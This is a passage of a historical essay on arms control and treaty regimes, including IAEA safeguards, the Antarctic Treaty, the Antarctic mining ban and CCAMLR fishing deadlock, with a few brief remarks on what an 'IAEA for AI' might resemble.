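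The French member of the Board reportedly called the whole enterprise premature. Negotiators who act before an industry exists risk designing an organisation for the wrong future. The Agency spent its first years largely on work the Statute does not mention, such as promoting the use of radioisotopes in medicine and agriculture.

Suppliers could also bypass the Agency. The United States sold reactors and fuel under its own bilateral agreements, with its own inspectors, and other sellers sometimes asked for no inspection at all. In 1963 South Africa agreed to sell France a large amount of uranium without safeguards, at a third of the price quoted by Canada, which had insisted on them. A buyer with such an offer had no reason to accept the Agency's terms.

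The Board adopted its first safeguards rules in 1961, and they covered only small reactors. Inspectors made their first visit in 1962, to a research reactor in Norway. From 1963 American and Soviet views on safeguards began to converge. Both governments wanted to keep the bomb from spreading, and the Soviets were especially worried about West Germany. By 1968 the Board had extended the rules to large reactors, reprocessing plants and fuel factories, but they still applied only to items a state had agreed to put under safeguards.

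The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and entered into force in 1970, closed much of that gap. It divides its members into five states that had exploded a nuclear weapon before 1967 and all the others. The others promise never to acquire one and accept safeguards on all the nuclear material in their peaceful activities, whether they bought it or made it. In return, the treaty recognises their right to civilian nuclear technology, and all members agree to pursue negotiations on disarmament. The Agency worked out the detailed terms of these safeguards, known as comprehensive safeguards, in 1971. Nearly every state has joined, but India, Pakistan and Israel never did.

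Comprehensive safeguards formally covered all nuclear material, but inspectors mostly checked what governments had declared, at agreed points in declared buildings. Iraq exploited this in the 1980s. It was a party to the NPT, and inspectors regularly visited its research centre at Tuwaitha, but Iraqi scientists were working on a secret enrichment programme, partly in other buildings at the same site. Inspectors uncovered the programme only after Iraq's defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, when the Security Council gave them far wider powers.

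The Board responded in 1997 with the Additional Protocol, an optional agreement. States that accept it must also report their uranium mines, nuclear research and manufacture of equipment such as centrifuges. Inspectors can visit more places, often at 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces to test for microscopic traces of uranium or plutonium. More than 140 states now have a protocol in force. People who propose an "IAEA for AI" have in mind inspectors who look for secret plants as well as checking declared ones, which is closer to the system of 1997 than to the original one of 1957.

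The Agency gained its extra powers after particular failures, and states could still refuse them. Röhrlich finds that governments adopted only the instruments they were willing to agree on, not the most foolproof ones. In North Korea, for example, inspectors took samples in 1992 and found that the country had probably separated more plutonium than it had declared. The Agency asked to see two more sites, North Korea refused, and the Board reported the country to the Security Council in 1993. The accounting had revealed the discrepancy, but North Korea announced its withdrawal from the NPT in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006.

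### Did the help spread the bomb?

Critics of the bargain argue that the help did more to spread weapons than the inspection did to stop them. Summerscales, for example, blames the weapons programmes of France, India and Pakistan on Atoms for Peace. France is a weak example, much weaker than India, because French scientists had started a reactor in 1948, five years before Eisenhower's speech.

On 18 May 1974 India exploded a nuclear device in the Rajasthan desert. Dimitri Perricos, one of two IAEA inspectors visiting the country, learned of it from newspaper front pages at a hotel, according to Reyes (2024). The plutonium came from a research reactor that used American heavy water. Canada had agreed to supply the reactor in the spring of 1956, before states had signed the IAEA's Statute. India had promised to use it only for peaceful purposes but had not accepted inspectors there. India called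 the test a "peaceful nuclear explosion" and denied breaking the promise. Canada disagreed and ended its nuclear cooperation with India.

The Indian case therefore shows the danger of giving nuclear help in exchange for a promise alone. It is weaker evidence against help that comes with inspection, because safeguards on that reactor would at least have made the diversion hard to hide. However, India extracted the plutonium in a plant it had built itself, with expertise that owed a good deal to foreign training, and inspectors who account for plutonium cannot take back such expertise.

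In *Spreading Temptation*, Matthew Fuhrmann (2009) tested the wider claim on more than 2,000 civilian nuclear cooperation agreements signed between 1950 and 2000. Using yearly data for each country, and allowing for influences such as wealth and military disputes, Fuhrmann found that countries with more agreements under which they could receive help were more likely to start a weapons programme and more likely to acquire a bomb, especially if they also faced threats to their security. Even help that looks harmless, such as training scientists, was associated with a higher risk.

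The result is hard to interpret because a government that already wants a bomb has good reason to seek civilian help, so cooperation could be an effect of that ambition as much as a cause. Agreements are also a crude measure of cooperation, since some led to reactors and others to very little. And only ten states have ever built nuclear weapons, so the data contain few successful weapons programs, however many agreements they cover.

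Matthew Kroenig, in *Importing the Bomb* (2009), traced the danger to a narrower class of help, namely bomb designs, weapons-grade material, and plants for enrichment or reprocessing. Kroenig was among the scholars who challenged Fuhrmann's conclusions in the journal *International Security* in 2010. Nicholas Miller, in *Why Nuclear Energy Programs Rarely Lead to Proliferation* (2017), accepted that a civilian programme makes a bomb technically easier to build but argued that it also makes one politically harder, because foreign governments are more likely to notice a weapons effort in a country with a civilian programme, and that country has more to lose from sanctions if it depends on imported fuel and reactors. Miller found that states with nuclear energy programmes had not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons.

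None of these three works isolates the IAEA's own aid. *Talking Peace, Making Weapons* (2014), by Robert Brown and Jeffrey Kaplow, does, and it separates the Agency's projects on the nuclear fuel cycle (the steps from uranium mining to the handling of used fuel) from its work in fields such as medicine and farming. States that received fuel-cycle aid were more likely to pursue weapons. As in the other studies, governments that already wanted weapons may have asked for more help, but the finding is still awkward for the Agency, which was supposed to prevent the misuse of this aid. In 2009 the US Government Accountability Office complained that Iran, Syria, Sudan and Cuba together received more than $55 million in Agency aid between 1997 and 2007.

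Whether the bargain kept some countries from building bombs is harder to measure. In the 1990s Fischer estimated that 40 to 50 countries could make a simple nuclear device, but only nine countries have nuclear weapons today. Fischer thought this restraint was mainly political, and alliances with a nuclear power explain part of it. I don't think these studies justify blaming civilian aid alone for the spread of weapons, but the evidence does suggest that enrichment and reprocessing technology should never have been part of the exchange.

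### Iran

Iran has been a party to the NPT since 1970, so comprehensive safeguards apply to it. In 2002 an exiled opposition group revealed secret nuclear sites there. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024) recounts what followed. Inspectors found violations, the Agency reported Iran to the Security Council, and the Council imposed sanctions. In 2015 Iran accepted strict limits and closer inspection in return for relief from sanctions. The United States left that deal in 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Iran kept to the limits at first and then began to exceed them.

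On 12 June 2025 the Board declared Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations, and the same day Iran told the Agency about a new enrichment plant at Isfahan. Inspectors planned to visit it on 13 June, but Israel began bombing Iran that day, and the United States later joined in. Seventeen months later the Agency still did not know exactly where the plant was or whether it held nuclear material, according to Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026). Nuclear facilities were attacked again in the war that began on 28 February 2026, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN nuclear watchdog urges Iran to take ‘steps’ towards inspections*.

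Iran has not let inspectors return to any of the sites bombed in June 2025. Murphy (2026), in *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*, reported on 19 November that the only inspections in the previous quarter had been at the undamaged Bushehr power station. The main concern is Iran's highly enriched uranium. The Agency estimates that Iran had 440.9 kilograms of it on 13 June 2025 and cannot establish how much remains or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). Iran had enriched it to as much as 60 per cent, and at that level it would contain about 265 kilograms of uranium-235, more than ten significant quantities.

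The United States, Britain, France and Germany accuse Iran of stonewalling and say no technical obstacle prevents inspection. EconoTimes' *U.S. and European Powers Press Iran to Restore IAEA Site Access* (2026) reports that Iran cites security concerns and an American offer of rewards for nuclear information. The bombing has made the original exchange less attractive to Iran, because inspectors' findings could help an enemy choose its next targets. The Agency cannot enter the sites by force. It can report Iran to the Security Council again, but Russia and China have disputed the return of UN sanctions since September 2025 and can veto new ones.

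## Antarctica: setting territorial claims aside

In Antarctica, unlike in Iran, inspectors can enter another country's base without its permission. The twelve governments that signed the Antarctic Treaty in 1959 agreed to this even though they disputed who owned the land, a question the treaty still leaves open.

### Seven claims and two objectors

Britain, New Zealand, France, Australia, Norway, Chile and Argentina all claimed parts of Antarctica between 1908 and the 1940s. Most of the claims are wedges that narrow towards the South Pole. The British, Argentine and Chilean wedges overlap on the Antarctic Peninsula, which points towards South America, and this dispute was behind the shooting at Hope Bay in 1952. The British called the peninsula Graham Land and the Chileans called it O'Higgins Land; Time's 1959 article *The Antarctic Thaw Over the Ice* gives both names. No country claimed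 the wedge facing the Pacific, which is sixty degrees of longitude wide.

The United States and the Soviet Union recognised none of the seven claims. William Muntean of the Antarctic Intelligence Group traces the American policy to 1924, when Secretary of State Charles Evans Hughes declared that the United States would not recognise sovereignty over areas that nobody could settle. But both superpowers also kept the option of making a claim themselves, and neither had said how much land it might want. *Memorandum From the Director of the National Security Council Secretariat* (Boggs, 1957) circulated a draft American policy that describes "important potential claims" based on discovery and research. The draft calls the possible Soviet claim "tenuous" because it rested on one Russian voyage of 1819–21. Moscow nevertheless insisted on taking part in any territorial settlement.

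In 1948 the United States had tried to end the dispute by merging the claims. It first suggested a UN trusteeship, the system under which states governed some former colonies on the UN's behalf. It then suggested a condominium, in which it and the seven claimants would pool their claims and run the continent together. Neither proposal succeeded. When the State Department reconsidered the condominium in 1957, it doubted that Argentina and Chile would ever give up sovereignty, even to a group of friendly states. It also expected the plan to provoke a Soviet claim, and saw no way for the eight states to make Soviet personnel leave.

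In 1948 Chile replied to the American scheme with a more modest idea from Julio Escudero, a law professor. Governments would leave the claims as they stood and agree that nothing anyone did in Antarctica over the next few years would affect those claims. Nobody adopted the plan at the time, but it resembles what the twelve governments agreed to in 1959.

### From the Geophysical Year to Washington

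The International Geophysical Year, a programme of coordinated research, ran from July 1957 to December 1958. Scientists from 67 countries took part, and twelve of the countries worked in Antarctica. Their governments treated the research as having no bearing on territorial claims, so scientists could put stations wherever they needed them. The Soviet Union put one at the south geomagnetic pole and another at the Pole of Inaccessibility, the hardest point on the continent to reach, as Musto recounts in Americas Quarterly's *Argentina, Chile and the Antarctic Treaty That Eased Cold War Tensions*. Three of the four Soviet bases still active in 1959 were on land that Australia claimed.

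When American scientists proposed extending the programme by a year, the Australian government sent a secret cable objecting to anything that might help the Soviets stay on. The cable is now in the National Archives of Australia's *International scientific cooperation in Antarctica*.

The United States at first meant to respond with a claim of its own. In the draft that Boggs circulated, the question was "not whether to assert a claim but when", and the tentative date was 1 January 1959, the day after the Geophysical Year ended. But no senior official seemed eager to spend money on it. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the 328th Meeting of the National Security Council* (1957) records that President Eisenhower thought the country would probably need no permanent stations in Antarctica after the research programme ended.

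The policy changed within a year, mainly because of Paul Daniels, the diplomat who handled Antarctica for the State Department. Daniels wanted an international arrangement that included the Soviet Union, but the armed forces disliked the idea. Admiral Arleigh Burke, who headed the Navy, pointed out that it was spending heavily at McMurdo, on land New Zealand claimed, and worried about "building a house on someone else's lot", according to the U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at a Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958).

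Two weeks later the Joint Chiefs of Staff supported territorial claims and opposed internationalisation. Burke said that the United States lived up to its agreements and the Soviets did not. Daniels answered that the Soviets would probably keep their bases in any case, and that Americans would have a better chance of seeing what happened there under an international arrangement. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Discussion at the Department of State-Joint Chiefs of Staff Meeting* (1958) also notes a message from New Zealand's government that a conference had no prospect of success unless the Soviets came.

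Eisenhower sided with the diplomats. On 3 May 1958 he announced that the United States had invited the eleven other countries with Geophysical Year programmes on the continent to discuss its future (Eisenhower 1958, *Statement by the President Concerning Antarctica*). They were the seven claimants, the Soviet Union, Belgium, Japan and South Africa. Over the following eighteen months their representatives held about sixty secret meetings, as Paul Berkman records in an article printed alongside Beck's *Fifty years on*. When the formal conference opened in Washington on 15 October 1959, the delegates already had draft articles to work from.

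The U.S. Department of State's *Position Paper Prepared in the Department of State* lists the terms the American delegation had to secure in the treaty, including peaceful use, a right of inspection and a freeze on claims. The United States was not to sign unless the Soviet Union and all seven claimants signed too, so any one of those eight governments could block the agreement.

Argentina and Chile, wary of losing their claims, wanted the treaty to last only ten years. The compromise lets any state with a vote call a review conference after thirty years. The treaty has no end date, but many people have since mistaken the thirty-year mark for one. Beck found the error in newspapers and even in Daniels's own later account.

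### How Article IV freezes the claims

Article IV deals with ownership. Its first paragraph makes three statements about what the treaty does not mean, each protecting a different group of governments. The wording below comes from the UK Foreign Office's *The Antarctic Treaty* (1961).

Under paragraph 1(a), the treaty is not a renunciation of "previously asserted rights of or claims to territorial sovereignty". This reassured the seven claimants. Australia, for example, could sign and keep its claim to 42 per cent of Antarctica.

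Under paragraph 1(b), no party gives up or weakens "any basis of claim" it may have. A basis of claim is evidence a government could later use to support a claim, such as a voyage of discovery. This clause was for the United States and the Soviet Union, which had such evidence but had not yet claimed any territory.

Paragraph 1(c) leaves each party as free as before to recognise or reject anyone else's claim. Without it, a claimant might have argued that other governments had implicitly accepted its claim by signing the treaty. France, a claimant, tried to leave this clause out in the first days of the conference. The American delegation told the French that the clause was essential, as Phleger (1959) reported to Washington in *Memorandum From the Head of the U.S. Delegation*, and it stayed in the treaty.

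Under the second paragraph, nothing anyone does while the treaty is in force can be "a basis for asserting, supporting or denying a claim", and no party may make a new claim or enlarge an old one.

Suppose the Soviet Union builds a new base in 1965 on land that Australia claims. Under the ordinary law of territory, a state can gain title to land by occupying it openly for long enough while its rival does nothing. Australia would therefore have to protest, and perhaps send its own people. The Soviet Union would have a reason to keep the base open every winter, even if it had no research to do there.

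Under Article IV, the Soviet Union cannot cite the base to support a claim of its own, or as evidence that Australia does not control the area. Australia therefore does not need to remove the base or build a bigger one nearby to protect its claim. Soviet scientists can accept help from an Australian ship without either side conceding anything about who owns the land. If the treaty ever lapsed, both governments would have to argue from what had happened before June 1961, when it entered into force.

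The freeze treats the original twelve parties alike but disadvantages countries that joined later. A party with no Antarctic history before 1961 cannot now acquire a basis for a claim, while the United States and Russia keep theirs. Article IV also does not settle how Antarctica is governed day to day. If a French mechanic assaults a Belgian on land that Norway claims, the treaty does not specify whose courts should try the case, and Article VIII only requires the governments concerned to consult each other.

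Young's veil of uncertainty doesn't describe this bargain very well. Nobody knew whether the land would ever be worth having, but the claimants knew exactly which land they wanted, and Argentina, Chile and Britain knew that their claims overlapped. They could agree because Article IV gave none of them anything at another's expense.

### Soldiers, explosions and inspectors

Article I reserves Antarctica for peaceful purposes. It bans military bases, fortifications, manoeuvres and the testing of any type of weapon, but allows military personnel and equipment to support research. The United States needed that exception because its Navy ran the ships and aircraft that supplied its scientists. Burke had warned that a ban on anything with a military use would be hard to define, since an airfield built for scientists can also take bombers. The treaty deals with this by restricting activities according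 to their purpose rather than the equipment they use. It also does not affect rights on the high seas, so submarines with nuclear missiles may still pass through the Southern Ocean.

The ban on weapons tests already covered nuclear weapons, but the conference nearly broke down over "peaceful" nuclear explosions, which some American scientists hoped to use for research and large engineering works. Four days in, Argentina surprised the other delegations by proposing to ban these too, because of the danger of fallout. The other southern countries liked the idea, and New Zealand wanted to add a ban on radioactive waste. The United States objected. American officials suspected that Argentine diplomats who sided with the opposition at home were using the issue to embarrass their president, Arturo Frondizi.

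In early November the delegates debated a compromise from Australia and Argentina that would let a country set off a peaceful nuclear explosion after notifying and consulting the others. Phleger's *Memorandum From the Head of the Delegation to the Conference on Antarctica* reported that the Soviet Union preferred a complete ban because exceptions would undermine Article I and complicate inspection. This was reasonable, since an inspector cannot easily tell a peaceful nuclear device from a bomb. But the Soviets also said they could accept a treaty without an article on the subject, so the pressure for a ban came mostly from Southern Hemisphere countries.

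Nuclear explosions were the last issue the conference resolved, and the United States gave way. Article V prohibits all nuclear explosions and the disposal of radioactive waste. Musto argues that Washington wanted a propaganda victory, a barrier to Soviet missiles in Antarctica and a way to stop communist China from gaining an unregulated foothold there, and would not give these up for the sake of peaceful explosions. Moore (2008) is more critical of the United States, arguing in *Particular generalisation* that it had hoped to keep the right to conduct nuclear tests in Antarctica. Moore also credits the anti-nuclear movement of the period with influencing the ban. Nuclear reactors remained legal. The United States ran a defective one at McMurdo from 1962 to 1972, and later had to ship more than 12,000 tons of contaminated soil back to California.

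American officials also worried that the treaty would set a precedent. Musto (2019), in *Antarctic Arms Control at 60*, finds that they first justified arms control in Antarctica as an isolated measure, and that the Defense Department particularly feared a precedent for outer space. Argentina's delegates, according to Musto, were delighted to have set a precedent. Herman Phleger, who led the American delegation, eventually agreed with them and told Congress that the treaty was a precedent for disarmament and "the law of space". The Outer Space Treaty later borrowed from the Antarctic Treaty, as the Defense Department had feared.

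Article VII lets every state with a vote appoint its own citizens as observers. They have "complete freedom of access at any time to any or all areas", including stations, equipment, and ships and aircraft that are unloading, and they may also inspect from the air. Each party must give advance notice of its expeditions and of any military personnel it sends, so observers know roughly what to expect. Observers answer only to their own country's courts, to avoid arguments about whose law applies on claimed land.

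These inspections are cheaper and more intrusive than the IAEA's because no agency runs them and no host government has to agree to them. Even so, American officials drew up instructions in 1961 that allowed a foreign observer to look at a secret document only long enough to establish that it was a document. Owen (1961) called the exercise "one of the first instances of development of 'inspection law'". The treaty sets no penalty for a violation. Observers report to the other voting states, which can protest, and a dispute goes to the International Court of Justice only if every party to it consents.

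Such light inspection can work because Antarctica is so hard to live in. A secret base would need supply ships or aircraft, which other countries would have a fair chance of noticing. The parties also had little to hide, since nobody had yet built anything there that the treaty banned.

### Why agreement came in 1959

Governments gave up little by accepting limits because, as far as anyone knew, Antarctica was worth little. The draft that Boggs circulated describes it as having "little or no present economic value". But its value was just as low in 1948, when the American schemes failed, so low value may have been necessary for agreement but cannot explain its timing. Governments also cared about what they might find later, and the same draft lists access to useful natural resources among American objectives. The negotiators avoided the issue by leaving minerals out of the treaty, which postponed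 that argument until the 1970s.

Article IV offered the claimants better terms than the condominium proposed in 1948, which would have required them to hand over their sovereignty. They now had only to stop adding to their claims. In return, the two superpowers gave up the chance to base claims on their new bases. This concession cost nobody any money, but it was a side payment of a sort, which is the sixth condition that the theory suggests.

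In 1948 the United States could still imagine settling the territorial claims among friendly countries, but by 1958 the Soviet Union had stations in Antarctica that nobody could remove. Beck thinks that governments cared less about using Antarctica for military purposes than about keeping the other side from doing so. The military danger was probably small. American newspapers wrote about Soviet launching pads on the ice, but Beck notes that the missiles and submarines of the time had limited range and that Antarctic conditions would have made such bases very hard to run. John Heap, who worked on polar affairs at the British Foreign Office for nearly thirty years, thought that a "fear of chaos" over the claims was a principal motive and that altruism played no part.

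The scientists' contribution is harder to judge. Eisenhower presented the treaty as a way to continue the cooperation of the Geophysical Year, and most American scientists favoured an international arrangement. In private, officials could be more cynical. Henry Dater, an American official, wrote in July 1959 that science was "the shield behind which these activities are carried out". The Geophysical Year alarmed governments as much as it united them, because it had brought the Soviets to land claimed by Australia. Its practical contributions are clearer. It gave the United States a list of countries to invite and a date by which to act. For eighteen months it also tested the rule that a research station has no bearing on ownership, which Article IV then made permanent.

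The timing was lucky as well. Nikita Khrushchev had visited the United States in September 1959, and Western delegates found their Soviet colleagues "unusually affable". Five months after the signing, the Soviet Union shot down an American U-2 spy plane, and relations soured. If the talks had run half a year longer, they might well have failed.

A small membership helped too, although an even smaller group of eight countries had failed in 1948. The organisers kept the group small on purpose, and American negotiators wanted to exclude countries with "a merely political interest" in the continent. In 1956 India had asked the UN to discuss Antarctica, partly because it feared nuclear tests there, but it dropped the request after Latin American countries opposed it. In July 1959 the Indian government was still objecting to "a conference of selected Powers", in a telegram held in the University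 of Maryland's archive.

Any member of the UN may join the Antarctic Treaty, but a country that joins after the twelve original parties gets a vote only while it carries out "substantial scientific research activity" in Antarctica, such as setting up a station or sending an expedition. India sent its first expedition in the southern summer of 1981–82, joined the treaty in August 1983 and got a vote the following month. The original parties keep their votes whether or not they do research. New measures need the approval of every state with a vote, a rule that reassured the claimants in 1959 and now often produces deadlock.

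## Antarctic mining: from a licensing treaty to a ban

The negotiators of the 1959 Antarctic Treaty put off the argument over minerals. It came back in 1973, when a scientific drilling ship found traces of hydrocarbon gas under the Ross Sea a few months before the price of oil quadrupled. In 1977, before anyone had found a deposit worth mining, the treaty parties agreed to hold off on exploration while they worked on rules.

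The US Congress's Office of Technology Assessment (1989), in *The Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, explains why the parties did not wait for a major mineral find before negotiating. Geologists were learning more about the continent, extraction was becoming more feasible, and the parties feared that a major find without rules could weaken the whole treaty system. Once a deposit had a known location, one or more of the seven states with territorial claims would claim it, and every other country would have a reason to object. This reasoning is close to Young's argument for bargaining early.

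### What the mining convention would have allowed

In June 1988, after six years of talks, the parties adopted the Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities, or CRAMRA, which would have regulated mining without promoting or banning it. A company sponsored by a member government could have prospected without permission, but it would have needed the members' authorisation to explore a site in detail, and again to develop it.

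If a Japanese company had found signs of oil off a coast that Australia claims, Japan would have had to ask a commission, made up mainly of the treaty's voting states, to open the area. Japan would also have had to submit an environmental assessment showing that drilling would do no significant harm and that somebody could respond effectively to an accident. Every member of the commission would then have had to agree to open the area.

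If they did, they would set up a smaller, ten-member committee for that area, with four claimants (Australia among them) and six other states, always including the United States and the Soviet Union. The company's contract would need seven of the committee's votes, including at least three from claimants and four from the others, so two claimants could block the project. The company would need a further permit before it could produce any oil.

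No exploration could start until the parties had also agreed on a separate protocol setting out who would pay for accidents. CRAMRA left most of the detailed rules to its commission and committees, much as UNCLOS left the seabed mining code to the ISA, which still has not finished it.

The Office of Technology Assessment expected companies to find it hard to start exploring on these terms, but thought they were still better off with an agreement than without one. It also noted that CRAMRA was the first Antarctic agreement to give countries special rights because they claimed territory there. In exchange, these countries would give up any exclusive right to minerals on the land they claimed.

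CRAMRA's ratification rule also protected the claimants. The convention needed ratification by sixteen of the twenty voting states that had adopted it, including all seven claimants, the United States and the Soviet Union. Each of these nine governments could therefore veto it. Governments also had to accept or reject the convention as a whole, even if they disliked only one part.

### Two spills and two refusals

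CRAMRA's opponents wanted different things. From 1983, Malaysia and other developing countries used the UN General Assembly to demand a share in Antarctica's resources and in decisions about them. In 1986 the Assembly called for a moratorium on the mining talks until "all members of the international community can participate fully", in a resolution quoted in The Strategist's *The Moon’s Artemis Accords are no blueprint for mining Antarctica* (2024). Environmental groups wanted no mining at all. Greenpeace opened a small base on Ross Island in 1987 to campaign for a "world park", and publicised the rubbish around government stations.

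Two ships then ran aground within two months of each other. On 28 January 1989 the Bahia Paraiso, an Argentine supply ship also carrying tourists, struck rocks near the American Palmer Station and leaked about 600,000 litres of fuel close to penguin colonies. On 24 March the tanker Exxon Valdez spilled about 40 million litres of crude oil in Alaska. Neither ship was involved in Antarctic mining, but CRAMRA allowed mining only where somebody could deal with an accident, and the clean-up in Alaska went badly even though the tanker had just left a large oil port.

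In May 1989 Bob Hawke, the Australian prime minister, announced that Australia would not sign CRAMRA and would seek a ban on mining instead. France joined it. The undersea film-maker Jacques Cousteau had been campaigning there against the convention and gathered more than a million signatures. Australia's motives were partly financial. Its treasurer, Paul Keating, had objected that CRAMRA would weaken the country's claim to any revenue from minerals in its Antarctic territory. Either country's refusal was enough to stop the convention from entering into force.

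The Strategist credits the UN with defeating CRAMRA, which seems too generous. The Assembly's resolution was not binding, and the treaty parties still adopted the convention two years later. Nineteen states then signed, according to the list in the New Zealand Ministry of Foreign Affairs and Trade's *Convention on the Regulation of Antarctic Mineral Resource Activities*, and China and Japan did so after Hawke's announcement. The UN campaign may still have made it harder for a small group of states to defend a mining scheme they would run themselves. It is also hard to judge how much the spills added to a campaign already years old, but they came in the middle of the twelve months governments had to decide whether to sign.

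CRAMRA might have failed even without the claimants' veto. Of the twenty voting states that had adopted it, only fourteen signed, two short of the sixteen it needed. Some of the other six may have chosen not to sign because the Australian and French refusals had already made signing pointless.

### The ban and what can happen from 2048

The parties agreed on a ban little more than two years after Hawke's announcement, when no company held a mining licence and no government was collecting royalties. They adopted the Madrid Protocol on 4 October 1991, and it took effect on 14 January 1998, once all 26 states that had a vote in 1991 had ratified it. Article 7 reads: "Any activity relating to mineral resources, other than scientific research, shall be prohibited."

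The exception for research is a weak point because a seismic survey of the seabed looks much the same whether its purpose is to study the history of the ice or to look for oil. Russian ships have carried out such surveys for decades, and Russia describes the work as science.

Australian officials, including Tracey in *Twenty five years of the Protocol on Antarctic environmental protection*, have pointed out that the ban has no expiry date. Many people believe that it expires in 2048. This mistake, like the one about the thirty-year mark in the 1959 treaty, comes from a clause about review. From January 2048, fifty years after the protocol took effect, any voting state may call a conference to examine how it is working. The table sets out the rules in Article 25, from the Centre for International Law's *Protocol on Environmental Protection to the Antarctic Treaty* (1991).

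| | Amendment at any time | Amendment at a review conference, from 2048 |
|---|---|---|
| To adopt a change | All voting states (29 today) | A majority of parties, including three-quarters of the 26 states that had a vote in 1991 |
| To bring it into force | Ratification by all voting states | Ratification by three-quarters of voting states, including all 26 |
| To lift the mining ban | A binding legal regime for mining must be in force | The amendment must itself include such a regime |
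| If ratification stalls | The ban stays, and the protocol provides no exit | After three years any party may give notice, and leaves two years later |

The rules for bringing a change into force loosen only slightly in 2048. A change would then need ratification by three-quarters of the 29 voting states, including all 26 that had a vote in 1991, so each of those 26 keeps a veto. Only Bulgaria, the Czech Republic and Ukraine, which got their votes later, would lose their vetoes.

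The larger change is the right to leave, which the United States insisted on in 1991. Suppose a conference votes in 2049 to allow mining under strict rules, and France refuses to ratify. Any party could then give notice in 2052 and leave the protocol in 2054, although the 1959 treaty would still bind it. States could leave this way only if at least 20 of the 26 had first voted for the amendment, so seven opponents could prevent it. The ban is therefore much more secure than the talk of 2048 suggests, but it may not last if most of the governments that made it change their minds.

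### Fishing, where deadlock has the opposite effect

The mining ban stays in place when the voting states disagree, but disagreement over fishing in the seas around Antarctica leaves the fishing grounds open. The Commission for the Conservation of Antarctic Marine Living Resources (CCAMLR), whose members are 26 countries and the European Union, manages fishing there under a 1980 convention. Its members may fish unless they have specifically agreed to restrict it, whereas CRAMRA would have prohibited mining without permission. CCAMLR also decides by consensus, so a single formal objection from a participating state is enough to block a new restriction.

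In 2009 CCAMLR's members committed themselves to a network of marine protected areas, where they would limit or ban fishing. They have created only two, according to *CCAMLR fails to establish a new marine protected area in Antarctica* (Heath, 2026). They agreed on the second, in the Ross Sea, in 2016. On 30 October 2026 their annual meeting in Hobart ended without a new protected area for the tenth year running, according to *Antarctic protection talks fail for 10th year amid krill fishing dispute* (Heilprin, 2026). The main proposals cover the Weddell Sea, East Antarctica and the Antarctic Peninsula. *The Antarctic Deadlock* (Hong, 2025) lists the European Union, Norway, Australia, Chile and Argentina among their sponsors.

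Russia and China vetoed the proposals in 2025, according to Mongabay's *Antarctic conservation summit closes with stalemate on MPAs, krill fishing rules* (2025). They were probably the main objectors in 2026 too, although China's position had become more complicated. A week before the talks ended, Walters (2026) reported in *China's Antarctic marine protected area has a Soviet name* that China had proposed a protected area in the Cosmonauts Sea. China and Russia had blocked most such plans for about fifteen years before that.

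CCAMLR's *Report of the Forty-fourth Meeting of the Commission* (2025), the official record of the previous year's talks, contains the fullest account of the objections. China argued that the East Antarctic proposal had changed little since 2018, that its baseline data could not show whether the area was achieving its aims, and that it lacked a workable plan for research and monitoring. Russia objected to using penguins as the main indicator for the Peninsula, because the area is also supposed to protect whales, open-water species and life on the seafloor.

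The record attributes other objections only to "some Members". These Members said that the sponsors had identified no threat in the Weddell Sea, that other measures already closed much of it to fishing, and that such a large area would be difficult and expensive to monitor. They also wanted an end date for each area, and doubted that closing water to fishing could protect it from climate change.

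Most members replied that CCAMLR's rules require only the priority elements of a monitoring plan before it creates a protected area, and that a precautionary body need not wait for a threat. They described the penguins as a case study. Supporters of the first phase of the Weddell Sea plan cited more than 100 data layers. The objectors are right that nobody can tell whether a closure works without knowing what lived there before. But requiring complete data and a finished plan would keep a remote ocean open to fishing for a very long time.

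Supporters of protected areas also withhold their consent. Fishing countries want to catch more krill, the small shrimp-like animals that whales, seals and penguins eat. In 2025 most members said they would raise the catch limit around the Antarctic Peninsula and nearby islands only if the others accepted the protected area there. Some members wanted to treat the two issues separately.

A measure that spread the krill catch among smaller zones had already lapsed in 2024 because members could not agree to renew it. South Korea, which fishes for krill, told the 2025 meeting that a record catch had followed the lapse. The lapse may help explain the argument over end dates. A single objection can stop the renewal of a protected area that has an end date, or keep an area without one in place indefinitely.

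In 2022 the American government accused Russia of "an abuse of its commitment to participate in consensus-based decision-making", according to The New Daily's *Russia, China block Antarctic protections* (2022). The Lowy Institute's *Fundamental governing principle Antarctic Treaty System under threat* complains more broadly that Russia and China now veto what they dislike without looking for a compromise. The 2026 talks were somewhat more hopeful. Key members agreed to meet before the 2027 session to work on the Peninsula area and the krill rules together, according to Eco News' *The Tide Is Turning* (2026).

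### Whether the rule now prevents change

The Antarctic Treaty's annual meeting, which works by the same rule, brought representatives of 58 states to Hiroshima in May 2026. In a step towards greater openness, the minutes appeared less than a month later, possibly faster than ever before, after a push by Australia, the Netherlands and South Korea, according to Walters (2026), in *Antarctica’s ‘Ice Curtain’ actually cracks as secretive Treaty meeting minutes released*.

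Rules on liability have taken much longer. In 2005 the parties adopted an annex to the Madrid Protocol on who pays for environmental emergencies, a subject that had already caused trouble in the CRAMRA talks. The annex takes effect only when every state that had a vote in 2005 has approved it, and the Australian Antarctic Division's *The Madrid Protocol* lists it as still not in force.

The need for consensus has not always prevented change, since governments agreed to ban mining in 1991 and to protect the Ross Sea area in 2016. But there was no Antarctic mining industry in 1991, whereas krill fishing has fleets and customers. This fits the hypothesis that agreement is harder once private users are entrenched, though relations between Russia and the West were also far better in 1991 than they are now.

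Majority voting would be hard to introduce and might not achieve much more. CCAMLR's members could replace the consensus rule only by amending the convention, and all of them would have to ratify the amendment. The Office of Technology Assessment saw that a state which wants a veto has to grant one to others, and few governments, least of all the claimants, would give up theirs first. A member can declare, within 90 days of a decision, that it will not be bound by it. So if the majority created a protected area over Russian and Chinese objections, Russia and China could opt out and their ships could lawfully go on fishing there.

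## Outer space: two rivals ban what neither yet needed

On 22 September 1960, less than ten months after twelve governments signed the Antarctic Treaty, President Eisenhower asked the UN General Assembly to apply the treaty's principles to space. He proposed that no country claim the Moon or any other celestial body, engage in warlike activities there, or put weapons of mass destruction into orbit. These proposals became the core of the Outer Space Treaty. Agreement took another six years, while the United States and the Soviet Union raced to put people on the Moon.

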